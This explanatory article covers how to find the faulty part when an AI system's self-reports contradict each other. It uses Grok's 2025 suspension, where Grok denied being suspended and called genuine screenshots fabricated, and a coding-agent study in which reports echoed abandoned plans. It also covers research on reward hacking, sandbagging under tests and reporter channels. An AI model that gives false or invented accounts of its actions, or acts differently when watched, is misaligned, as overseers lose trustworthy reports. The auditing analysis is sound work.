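# Finding the faulty part when an AI system's reports about itself contradict each other

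## What is the problem when an AI system gives conflicting accounts of itself?

AI systems often make statements about their own behaviour, reasons, states or dispositions, called *self-reports*. For example, a coding agent summarises the changes it made, a chatbot gives a reason for refusing a request, or a model under test says what it would do in an imagined situation. Self-reports from one system sometimes contradict each other. An *auditor*, meaning anyone who questions the system and has to judge its answers, can tell from a real contradiction alone that something is wrong, but not where the fault lies. It could be in the system's conduct, in how the system describes that conduct, or in the questions and displays through which the description reaches the auditor.

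### The suspension of Grok in August 2025

On 11 August 2025, the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and runs on X. Users estimated that the suspension lasted less than thirty minutes, according to Gizmodo (2025). When the account came back, people asked Grok what had happened, and it gave conflicting answers.

In several answers, Grok attributed its suspension to a post in which it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists other explanations it gave: technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and users flagging incorrect answers. Grok also told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters and that the blunter posts that followed had set off flags for hate speech. Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations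 for Why It Was Deactivated* adds more, including mass reporting by users and a glitch that had caused inappropriate posts. In other answers, Grok denied that it had been suspended at all. When users produced screenshots of the suspended account, it replied several times that the images were fabricated, and once that "I couldn't reply to you" if the account were suspended.

X and xAI never properly explained the suspension. Musk called it "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to Musk's reply.

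X either suspended the account or did not, so Grok's denials of the suspension and its explanations for it cannot both be right. Musk's own remarks show that the denials were false. Some of the explanations could be true together, since a glitch could have produced the posts, users could have reported them in large numbers, and X could then have suspended the account under its rule on hateful conduct. But nothing outside Grok's own answers supports any of these explanations. Al-Sibai looked for the original post about Gaza and could not find it.

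Grok was also probably in no position to answer, because X suspended the account, and doing so did not have to involve the network that writes Grok's posts. The reply about being unable to reply reads like an inference from the fact that Grok was answering. That inference would have been good if the user had asked about that moment, but the question was about an earlier half-hour. A month before, Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* had described a similar failure involving something Grok did do. Grok dismissed a screenshot of one of its own posts as fake, while the reporter had a screen recording that showed the post was real.

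### How a language model produces an answer

Grok is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same question, worded identically, can get different answers.

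The prompt is the text that the network starts from. Besides the user's question, it usually includes standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and sometimes search results or files. Changing any of these can change the answer, often by more than sampling does.

Nothing in this loop records why a given token was chosen. The network computes many intermediate numbers to produce each token, but by default the software does not make them available to later conversations. It passes on only text, and even that takes some arranging. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise tells developers to send the full history each time, except when using a beta feature that keeps a conversation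 on its servers and drops it five minutes after the last request. Its documentation adds that Claude need not have produced the earlier turns attributed to it, since a developer may write them. A model asked "why did you say that?" may therefore be explaining words it never produced.

However, as long as the earlier exchange is still in the prompt, the network processes it again and rebuilds some of the internal state it had the first time. Whether its explanations use that state is an empirical question, which a later section discusses. Products can also add memory, such as notes or logs, and a model may have learned accurate general facts about itself in training. So Musk's remark that Grok did not know the reason for its suspension is plausible, but it does not follow that self-reports are always worthless. An answer that a model composes on the spot can still be correct, though it looks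 the same as an invented one.

### Policy, reporter and interface

The fault could be in the policy, the reporter or the interface. The *policy* is the part or function of the system that produces its decisions and actions. In Grok's case, it produced the posts before the suspension. The *reporter* is the part or function that produces statements about the policy, such as Grok's answers to users who asked what had happened. In a chatbot, one network normally does both jobs, so the two terms refer to different functions and not necessarily to separate parts. The *interface* is everything between the reporter and the auditor: the wording of the question, the template around it, the required answer format, the sampling, and the software that extracts and displays the result.

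Users question Grok by tagging its account under a post, and it often replies in a post of under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. That leaves little room to list several possible causes and express doubt. Readers then see the answers as screenshots, without the preceding context. Gizmodo reproduced screenshots in which Grok blamed the posts about Gaza, but could not verify them.

If Musk was right that the suspension was a dumb error, X's moderation system, or somebody operating it, may have caused it rather than any of these parts. The incompatible answers would still need explaining. The fault behind an event can be in a different place from the fault behind contradictory reports of it, so an auditor who finds one may still have to look for the other.

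In a case from January 2026, the conflict came mostly from the interface. Grok had generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls, and a user asked it for a heartfelt apology. Grok produced one that expressed deep regret and mentioned a failure in safeguards. Other users asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got a text that called the affair a big fuss over pixels. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) presented the two texts together. They cancel out as evidence of Grok's attitude to the event, and they differ because the users had specified the attitude in their requests. Anyone who saw only the outputs would have thought the system was contradicting itself.

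The press mostly saw one output. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected the headlines, including one from Reuters that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images" and one from CNBC about Grok blaming lapses in safeguards. Readers could easily conclude that xAI had found a fault and was fixing it, though Techdirt saw no evidence of either and pointed out that Grok was still producing such images days later.

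In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had not asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) recounts his exchange with the AI agent that had filled his shopping cart. The agent confirmed that it had added four cartons of 18 and said it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in Smith's photo of his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, the agent said it had added them "without any reason".

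This case is better documented than Grok's, because there is a cart, a delivery and a photo of the list. The policy clearly made a mistake. The reporter also made at least one, because it gave a cause that the photo ruled out. Its last answer, "without any reason", is hardly better, since something in the computation led to four cartons. The agent may have given that answer only because Smith had objected to the earlier one. If he had objected again, it might well have given another.

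### Why the location of the fault matters

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the bank's rules forbid any use of the applicant's postcode. The model reports in one session that it ignores postcodes and in another that it gives them some weight.

The policy may use postcodes on some applications and not on others, with each report accurate about the cases it covered. The bank then has to retrain the policy or remove the postcode from its input. Or the policy may never use postcodes, and the reporter's second answer may be false, generated because lenders often do use them and the explanation was plausible. Then the decisions are fine and the reporter needs retraining. It could also be that the second question used the word "location", the model's answer was about the country of residence, and a display that shortens answers to a single word turned this into a "yes".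 In that case the bank should rewrite the question and fix the display, without retraining anything.

Repairing the wrong part wastes money and can also do harm. If the policy is at fault and the bank trains the reporter until its answers agree, applicants will keep losing loans over their postcodes, and the bank will have removed the one symptom that could have alerted it. Rewording the question until the answers agree carries the same risk, since consistent answers may still be false. Retraining a sound policy may spoil correct decisions. If one network serves as both policy and reporter, training aimed at one function can also change the other.

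xAI has had to make this kind of attribution several times. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer told the public that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had taken it out at once, as Fortune (2025) reported. The fault sat in a line of text that the policy runs on, not in the trained network, and deleting the line was the whole repair. After Grok posted antisemitic and other extremist material in July 2025, xAI again blamed the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company's account was that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it, and that the underlying model was not the cause.

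The February attribution is more convincing because xAI publishes these prompts and the users who complained had read the line themselves. The company that gave the July account had an obvious reason to prefer it, since a stray instruction is less embarrassing than a bad model. Even if that account is true, one could reasonably hold the model partly at fault for following an instruction to match the tone of other posts when that meant praising Hitler. Whether it was at fault depends on what it was supposed to do with such an instruction, and "fault" has no definite meaning here until somebody has written that down.

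Grok was no help with this sort of question. AFP reports that when the AI expert David Caswell asked it who might have changed its system prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. That may have been a sensible guess, but an outsider could have made it just as well.

These stakes grow as people hand over longer tasks and read only the summary at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or running a test). The agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. Leaving out most actions is reasonable in a summary of some sixty of them. Two other results are more troubling. The reports were no less detailed in sessions that later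 needed human correction, so a sparse report is not a warning sign. And the further an agent's work departed from the plan it had stated at the start, the more its report tended to resemble that plan.

Such a comparison is possible only because something other than the reporter recorded the actions. *AgentLogs* (2026) provides a fuller record of 635,886 sessions of agents working on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each log holds the prompt, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the agent's reasoning text. The tool calls are evidence of what the policy did. But the model wrote the reasoning text, so an auditor who uses it to check a self-report may only be checking one self-report against another. The public has neither tool-call logs nor reasoning text for the suspension of Grok.

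### Two methods from other fields

Engineers have long had to find a broken part when they can see only that the whole system misbehaves, and two of their methods look adaptable to self-reports. One, model-based diagnosis, starts from a description of how a system behaves when every part works. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed it in the 1980s, largely to troubleshoot electronic circuits. They compared a circuit's behavior with the behavior expected from its design, then worked out the smallest sets of parts whose failure would explain the difference (the mathematics involves hitting sets).

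Spectrum-based fault localization is a statistical method from software debugging. A programmer runs a program many times and records which pieces of code each run used and whether the run passed or failed. Pieces whose use correlates strongly with failure get a high suspiciousness score, and the programmer inspects those first.

Neither method was made for language models, and there seems to be no established procedure for applying them to conflicting self-reports. Applying them is difficult partly because a circuit comes with a diagram and a program has source code divided into lines, whereas the policy and the reporter may be the same billions of numbers used in two ways.

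## Which parts of the system could be at fault?

A part is at fault when it departs from a stated description of how it should work. For an AI system, the auditor often has to write that description, and what counts as a fault depends on the description chosen.

### Faults in the policy, the reporter and the interface

For a policy, the description is a specification, such as the bank's rule against using postcodes. The policy is at fault if its decisions break that rule, or if it has no stable disposition where the specification calls for one. For instance, it might approve a loan application on one run and refuse the identical application on the next. Some randomness is harmless. If a chatbot gives way to a user's objection 30% of the time, that rate is a disposition that a reporter could state correctly. But if the rate shifts with details that should not matter, no single statement about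 the policy is true, and two accurate reports about different occasions can seem to contradict each other.

A reporter is at fault if it misstates the policy. A report is *faithful* if it matches what the policy does. By a stricter standard, a report is *grounded* if the internal state that drives the behaviour also causes the report. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture, so its report is faithful but not grounded.

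It is often hard to tell whether a model's report depends on the process it describes or on a stored fact about that process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that trained models to choose between options using random weights for the options' attributes, then asked them in a separate conversation how heavily each attribute counted. The reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Since the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. But training may have stored a fact about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves, and the models may have repeated that fact. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only needs a correct answer today, but one who will rely on the reports after the model's policy changes should ask for evidence that they depend on the policy itself, because a stored fact may not change with it.

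The interface is at fault if it alters the question on its way to the reporter or the answer on its way back. For example, the bank's display cut an answer about country of residence down to "yes".

### Eight links between a question and a score

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares language models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain ways with the measured rates. An appendix shows the places where this comparison can go wrong, as a pipeline with two branches that meet at one hidden quantity, the model's disposition.

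On the elicitation branch, the researcher turns an intention into a question. The model interprets the question, accesses some information about its own disposition, and expresses it in an answer, which the researcher converts into a prediction. On the behaviour branch, the same disposition, the test situation and random sampling together produce behaviour, which software scores. The links are labelled L0 to L7.

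L0 contains the assumptions that connect the branches: that a common disposition exists, that the same configuration of the model both answers and acts, and that asking the model questions does not influence how it acts. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can make these assumptions false. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, and the training also changed that behaviour. A fine-tuned model could therefore be partly describing how it behaved before the training.

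L1 is the wording of the question. The bank's auditor made an error here by writing "location" to mean postcodes. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 0.75 for its own reward hacking (gaming a scoring rule instead of doing the task properly) when the question described the situation loosely. When the question spelled out that this meant picking the wrong answer for points, the prediction fell to 0.00. They think the explicit wording sounded more incriminating, so some of the error probably arose later, when the model answered.

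L2 is how the model interprets the question. When asked whether it "would" drop a correct answer under pressure, a model tends to state a rule ("I would not") and give a rate of exactly zero. When asked the same about a typical assistant, it estimates a frequency. Blandfort and Pawar paired these answers item by item. In 27% of pairs, the model gave zero for itself and a higher figure for assistants in general, and in 3% it did the reverse.

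L3 is the model's access to facts about itself. The models' predictions fitted other models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that they drew on a general picture of AI assistants. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a different failure of access. Models that could not produce a word were allowed to reply that it was on the tip of their tongue. That reply should be more common when the model can recognise the word, but it was about equally common when the model could not. When the question came straight after a failed attempt, the models gave this reply far more often, but it was still almost unrelated to whether they could recognise the word (the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no connection).

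At L4 the model puts what it has accessed into an answer. PropensityBench tests whether AI agents misbehave under pressure. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly how often they would do so, every model gave the same flat denial. Asking which of two situations was more likely to cause misbehaviour produced somewhat informative answers, so at least part of the failure was in the reporting. On sycophancy, meaning here the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, some models got their self-ratings backwards, rating themselves strong where they failed.

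L5 is the researcher's reading of the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. When the hint was a user's opinion, one automatic classifier judged 97.3% of the cases faithful, and another judged 53.9% faithful from the same reasoning texts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) attributes such gaps to the classifiers' different criteria. A classifier that searches for keywords counts any mention of the hint, while others require more. The choice of classifier also reversed the ranking of some models.

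L6 is the step from disposition to behaviour. A model that recognises a test may act differently in it than in ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this, and they acknowledge that it could explain why frontier models almost never misbehaved in some of their tests.

The fault could be in the scoring (L7). According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents.

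### Is the list complete?

Blandfort and Pawar argue that the list of links is complete. The prediction depends only on the path from intention to answer to prediction, and the score only on the path from disposition to behaviour to score. The two paths share one hidden variable, the disposition, and the list includes every step on both. So if the prediction doesn't match the score, at least one link failed to preserve the relevant information. They also compared their scheme with classifications of error from survey research, test validity, and the study of attitudes and behaviour and of introspection. They found one omission, a respondent who retrieves the right evidence but weighs it badly, and added it to L3 without needing a new link.

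L0 may be missing an unstated assumption, so anyone who sorts real failures with the scheme still needs an "other" category. The claim covers only the places where something can fail, and the list of mechanisms at each place remains open.

The argument seems right, but completeness is easy to achieve when any forgotten assumption can be assigned to L0. The argument also doesn't show that a language model interprets a question, looks something up and composes an answer in separate steps. Survey researchers divide human answering into similar stages, but a network may not separate them. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that an invented account, a sincere but second-hand one and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript.

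The scheme compares one prediction with one score, so it also needs a small extension to cover contradictory self-reports. Each self-report has its own elicitation branch, with separate copies of L1 to L5, and both branches depend on L0. If the two reports concern the same disposition and cannot both be true, a link has failed in at least one branch, or L0 has failed for both. L6 and L7 matter only if the auditor also has a record of behaviour.

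### Fitting the links to the three parts

| Link | Step | Closest part | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Shared assumptions | Policy, if it has no stable disposition | A change of model version, or an effect of asking on acting, belongs to no single part |
| L1 | Question | Interface | The auditor usually writes the question |
| L2 | Construal | Reporter | Ambiguous wording makes it partly an interface fault |
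| L3 | Access | Reporter | In a single network, the policy may use the same internal states |
| L4 | Answer | Reporter | Sampling and a forced answer format belong to the interface |
| L5 | Researcher's reading | Interface, for parsing and display | The auditor's own inference lies outside the system |
| L6 | Behaviour | Policy | The test situation also shapes behaviour |
| L7 | Scoring | None | The fault lies in the auditor's measuring instrument |

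The mapping in the table misses one kind of fault, because a policy can break its specification without any link failing. If the bank's model uses postcodes on every application and says so every time, its reports match its behaviour and all eight links are sound, but the bank still has a faulty policy. The pipeline covers mismatches between what a model does and what its answers lead the researcher to expect, so the auditor has to check separately whether the model's conduct meets the specification.

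The reporter and the interface are also hard to separate at L4. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. In a pilot test on one such model, about 5% of the answers were usable in a chat format. They then restricted the output to the numbers on the answer scale, and every answer was usable. But a model restricted this way cannot output a refusal or an objection, so its answer does not show that it would have answered without the restriction.

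The auditor's own errors deserve more attention than they get in a scheme of three parts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failure verdicts from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong, mostly because the checking software had rejected a valid solution. One task required the battery percentage of a machine that had no battery information. Scoring can also be too lenient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study of airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the actions that changed a record broke the rules, even where the final database state was correct. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced ordinary-looking results to a grader that had not run and to an action the agent had never taken.

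Suppose an agent completes a task and reports that it did, but a faulty checker marks the task as failed. An auditor who trusts the checker will wrongly conclude that the policy failed and that the reporter covered it up. It is therefore safer to treat the auditor's reading and scoring as a fourth place where the fault could be.

### Where the reporter sits

How far an auditor can separate policy from reporter depends on how the developer has built the system. There are three main arrangements.

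The most common arrangement is a single network that people ask about itself, as users did with Grok. The reporter is then only a function of that network, so an auditor cannot remove it, test it alone or replace it, as an engineer would with a suspect component. Ordinary training also does not tie this function firmly to the policy. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that language models do not observe their internal states during training, so they can learn only implicit associations between those states and what they say about them.

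A developer can instead train a special reporting channel, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes. After the model has answered a user, a system message prompts it to report which instructions the answer should have satisfied, whether it satisfied each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

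Confession training keeps the rewards separate, but it changes the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produce the main answers, as Dietz, Wale and colleagues note in *Split Personality Training* (2026). They put their reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is off while the model answers and turns on afterwards to review the answer, so it cannot influence that answer. In one version, the adapter is also active while the network rereads the conversation, which slightly alters the internal states that the report draws on. In another, it turns on only after the answer, so the states stay as they were when the model acted, which matters to an auditor who wants grounded reports.

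Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained many variants of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each variant describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new variant. The variant alone produces the behaviour, but the variant and adapter together produce the report, so Geiping counts this as only partly a case of a model reporting on itself.

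*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the word "reporter" in a similar way. It describes a hypothetical network that predicts what a security camera will show, with a reporter attached as a second output that shares most of the computation. That reporter describes events in the world, while the reporters considered here describe a policy, but the paper's main worry applies to both. Developers can train a reporter only on questions whose answers people can check. On those questions, a reporter that translates what the network has inferred gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human observer would believe. Their answers can differ only where people cannot tell what happened, which is where an auditor most needs the report. A special channel can therefore pass every available check and still have a reporter fault.

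The third arrangement uses a separate network that reads the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers the policy computes. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models that take another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in plain language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes these oracles alongside natural language autoencoders, in which one model puts an activation into words and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those words.

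An auditor can retrain such a reader, replace it or compare several without changing the policy network. But the reader adds places where a fault can occur, such as the choice of which activations to read, and it may interpret the question differently. It is also only partly independent, because in both methods developers usually make it by fine-tuning a copy of the model it reads. If the reader contradicts what the policy network says about itself, the auditor is dealing with a disagreement between two reporters rather than one reporter's self-contradiction.

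### Two ways training may distort self-reports

When one network fills both roles, the training that turns it into an assistant also shapes how it describes itself. Plisiecki and colleagues propose that this post-training does so through two separate processes. *Persona installation* adds claims of a warm, absorbed and meaningful inner life, such as that little things make it happy. *Attribution gating* suppresses first-person claims that developers may consider unsafe, such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power. A gated model will still readily make the same claims when it answers as a simulated person.

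The questionnaire had 24 items for each process. Of the 206 models with openly available weights that took it, 183 gave enough valid answers to be scored. The sample included 67 pairs comparing a model before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the permitted inner life rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average change was positive for all eleven organisations that had made the models. This strongly supports installation, but some of the rise may be due to a change of format, because the models took the questionnaire in a restricted-number format before post-training and mostly in a chat format after it.

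The evidence for gating is more mixed. Post-training barely changed the average score for "unsafe" claims (+0.04), although individual models' scores rose or fell sharply. Larger models were no less likely than smaller ones to make such claims before post-training (a correlation of +0.11), but they were less likely to afterwards (−0.42). Plisiecki and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and say that it needs confirmation on new models.

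The clearest sign of a gate comes from an earlier round with 41 assistants. The lowest-scoring quarter endorsed statements of distress at a level of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a person. For the highest-scoring quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. So the low scorers could produce the content and withheld it only when answering as themselves. Base models already show a slight tendency to do this, and post-training seems to turn it into a firmer rule.

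Gating looks like a failure at L4 of the pipeline, since the model has the content available but does not apply it to itself. Installation is harder to place because it could supply a stock self-description at L3 or just a habit of phrasing at L4. The study measured how models present themselves and did not check their answers against behaviour or internal states, so it does not show whether either process makes a report false. It does give a reason to expect one kind of contradiction, in which a model denies a tendency when asked about itself but reports it when asked to speak as someone else. It also suggests that repeating a question will not expose such distortions. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave models the same items eight months apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93.

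## Do the reports really conflict, or does the interface make them look so?

Two reports contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. This is often hard to judge in free text, because similar words in a model's reports may refer to different things. An auditor has to work out what each report means before looking for the faulty part of the system.

### Turning two reports into claims

Suppose a school uses a model to mark essays. The model writes "I never use length" in one conversation and "Length can matter" in another. Although these statements sound like opposites, they conflict only if they match in behaviour, conditions, time and strength.

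"Using length" could mean that the model rewards length itself, or that long essays do better because they contain more argument. If the denial uses the first meaning and the other report uses the second, they describe different behaviour and both could be true. It is more precise to ask whether padding the essay without adding content would change its mark. Both reports may also be right if "never" referred to essays within the word limit and "can matter" to essays far below it, or if the school changed its marking instructions between the two conversations.

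Strength is the easiest of the four to overlook. Let D(e) = 1 if padding essay e would change its mark and D(e) = 0 if it would not, and let S be the set of essays under discussion. "I never use length" then means that D(e) = 0 for every essay in S. "Length can matter" has at least three readings:

- D(e) = 1 for at least one essay in S.
- D(e) = 1 for some essay outside S.
- Length could sway a marker, though not necessarily this one.

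Only the reading about an essay in S contradicts "never", and one such essay is enough. If the text doesn't settle which reading is right, the auditor can ask a narrower question, such as whether padding would have changed the mark of any of these fifty essays, though the answer will be another self-report with the same weaknesses. If that doesn't settle it either, it is better to record the pair as undetermined than as a contradiction. However, a model can also avoid contradictions by being vague. If it answers every question about itself with "it can matter", its reports will be consistent but give the auditor almost no information.

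*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small study of two Claude models, illustrates the difference between what could influence an answer and what did. The models estimated thirty quantities, such as the population of Senegal, after reading a sentence with a badly wrong figure. When told to list anything that "could bias" the estimate, they named the wrong figure in almost every trial. When told to list only what had actually changed the estimate, they named it in 8.9% of trials if they listed influences before estimating and in 5.0% if they did so afterwards. Both kinds of answer can be correct, because in 52 of the 60 combinations of question and model, the wrong figure pulled the typical estimate towards it by less than 15%, if at all.

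The study is weak evidence. Only AI models reviewed it, and its results refuted its original hypothesis that models report more influences before they commit to an answer than after. The scoring rule also became stricter between the two experiments. Under the old rule, 42 to 79% of a rescored sample of the models' answers to the "actually changed" question counted as naming the figure, depending on the group, so the wording alone had a much smaller effect than it appears from the headline numbers.

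### Telling disagreement from chance

Sampling alone can make a model contradict itself. If it answers "no" to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, two answers to that question will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single contradictory pair is therefore poor evidence that the model tends to answer two questions differently, and the auditor has to ask each question repeatedly.

Say the auditor asks the essay marker about length in two wordings that should be equivalent, 20 times each, in a new conversation every time. Wording A gets 18 "no" answers and wording B gets 5. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the wording made no difference. There are 23 "no" answers among the 40. If the wording were irrelevant, every way of distributing them over the 40 conversations would be equally likely, and the probability that exactly k of them fall under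 wording A would be

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 23 − k) / C(40, 23),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 18 this is 190 × 15,504 / 88,732,378,800, or about 0.000033. Adding the still more lopsided cases of 19 and 20 gives 0.000034, and doubling that to allow for equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.00007. Chance is not a plausible explanation, so the two wordings do get different answers. The test can't tell the auditor which wording gets the true one.

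If the counts are 12 and 9, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.53. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in more than half of such experiments. But this doesn't show that the wordings are equivalent. The observed gap is 15 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval for the real gap runs from −16 to +46, so the real gap could still be large. The auditor would need about 170 repeats of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 45%.

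The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but the way requests are served may make them dependent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August and September 2025 that sent some requests to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages then tended to go to the same wrong server, so twenty repeats in one session could all have been affected by the same fault. Spreading the repeats over separate sessions and alternating the two wordings is safer, because a change on the server would then affect both wordings.

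Some servers also return the probability of each token, which lets the auditor see how close "yes" and "no" were. This works well for one-word answers, but less well when the model reasons first and reaches its answer before stating it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that technical variation between runs hardly changes probabilities close to 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer is therefore most likely to flip for reasons unrelated to the question when "yes" and "no" are close in probability.

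### Changing the surrounding text and not the question

Even careful paraphrases of a question may differ slightly in meaning. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, avoided this problem by keeping the question fixed and changing only the text around it.

Szeider asked four models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new complaint. With each action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In the treatment runs, it could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning it to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, the extra tool was a plain status check. Each model did ten runs per condition, and none succeeded, so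 the state of the task stayed the same throughout.

After a model used the relief tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1 and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the other three models. After the neutral tool, the drops ranged from 0 to 0.57. Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test, but for GPT-5.1 the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). GPT-5.1's ratings started near 2, so they had little room to fall.

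In follow-up runs, the relief description lowered the ratings by 1.29 points even with a neutral reply, so the description alone was enough to lower them. Szeider also told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words like "strain" as cosmetic. The drop persisted in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

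One weakness is that the models chose when to use the tools. The relief tool's description recommended it for moments of "elevated processing strain", and an unusually high rating will often fall afterwards anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool, but this only partly answers the objection because that tool's description did not mention strain. Ratings over whole sessions are better evidence. Grok 4's ratings rose by 2.78 points from the early to the late stage of the control sessions, but by only 1.26 when it had the relief tool. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, the two increases were close (0.75 and 0.62). Having the models call the tool at random moments would settle the issue.

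In one example, Opus 4.5 called itself "frustrated" before using the tool and "cautiously optimistic" right after. These reports concern different moments, so they conflict only if the model's state stayed the same in between. The experiment held only the state of the task fixed. The model may have written what the tool's description led it to expect, or the description may have changed something inside the model that it then reported correctly, as a sugar pill may really reduce a patient's pain. Szeider's data fit both explanations. In either case, an auditor can't rely on the ratings to tell how the task is going, but the change in them does not prove a reporter fault.

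### Isolating the interface step by step

When repeated answers still conflict, the auditor can change one part of the interface at a time and see whether the conflict goes away. One part is the serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model. The table lists the steps in a sensible order, starting with the checks that need no new questions.

| Step | If the conflict disappears | If the conflict remains |
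|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the exact prompts | Chance or the state of the server contributed | The prompts are enough to reproduce it, so compare them for unintended differences |
| 2. Read the raw output | The parser or display created the conflict | The model produced both answers |
| 3. Fix the sampling | Random draws probably caused it | The two prompts lead to different answers even without chance |
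| 4. Change only the answer format | The format forced or cut off an answer | The formats tried do not explain it |
| 5. Change only the wording | A particular phrase was ambiguous or leading | The conflict does not depend on that phrase |
| 6. Use another serving stack | The settings or arithmetic of the original stack contributed | The cause is in the model or in something both stacks share |

Operators and researchers have documented faults at most of these steps, usually while investigating test scores, coding quality or tool calls. Self-reports pass through the same software, so the same faults could affect them, but nobody seems to have measured how often these faults make a model contradict itself.

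#### The prompt and the raw output

The exact prompt is the sequence of tokens that the model received, which can differ from what the auditor typed. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a serving program. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model made 218 successful tool calls, compared with about 1,300 on Moonshot's own service. When the engineer built the prompt by hand and sent it directly to the model, most of the failures disappeared. vLLM had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. In other prompts, an empty message had turned into a stray fragment of code. After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to roughly 1,000.

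The raw output also showed that Kimi K2 sometimes named a tool call "search:2" where the parser required "functions.search:2", so the parser discarded the whole call. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports a similar problem at a company that serves the same family of models. On a launch day, the company's overloaded gateway returned empty replies marked as successes. If an auditor's script counts an empty reply as "no problem reported", it records a self-report that the model never made.

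With a hosted product, outsiders often can't see the full prompt. For example, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI attributed Grok's extremist posts to an update to "an upstream code path", which introduced outdated instructions that stayed live for 16 hours. Someone who asked a question during those hours and repeated it afterward would have typed the same words, but the model would have received a different prompt.

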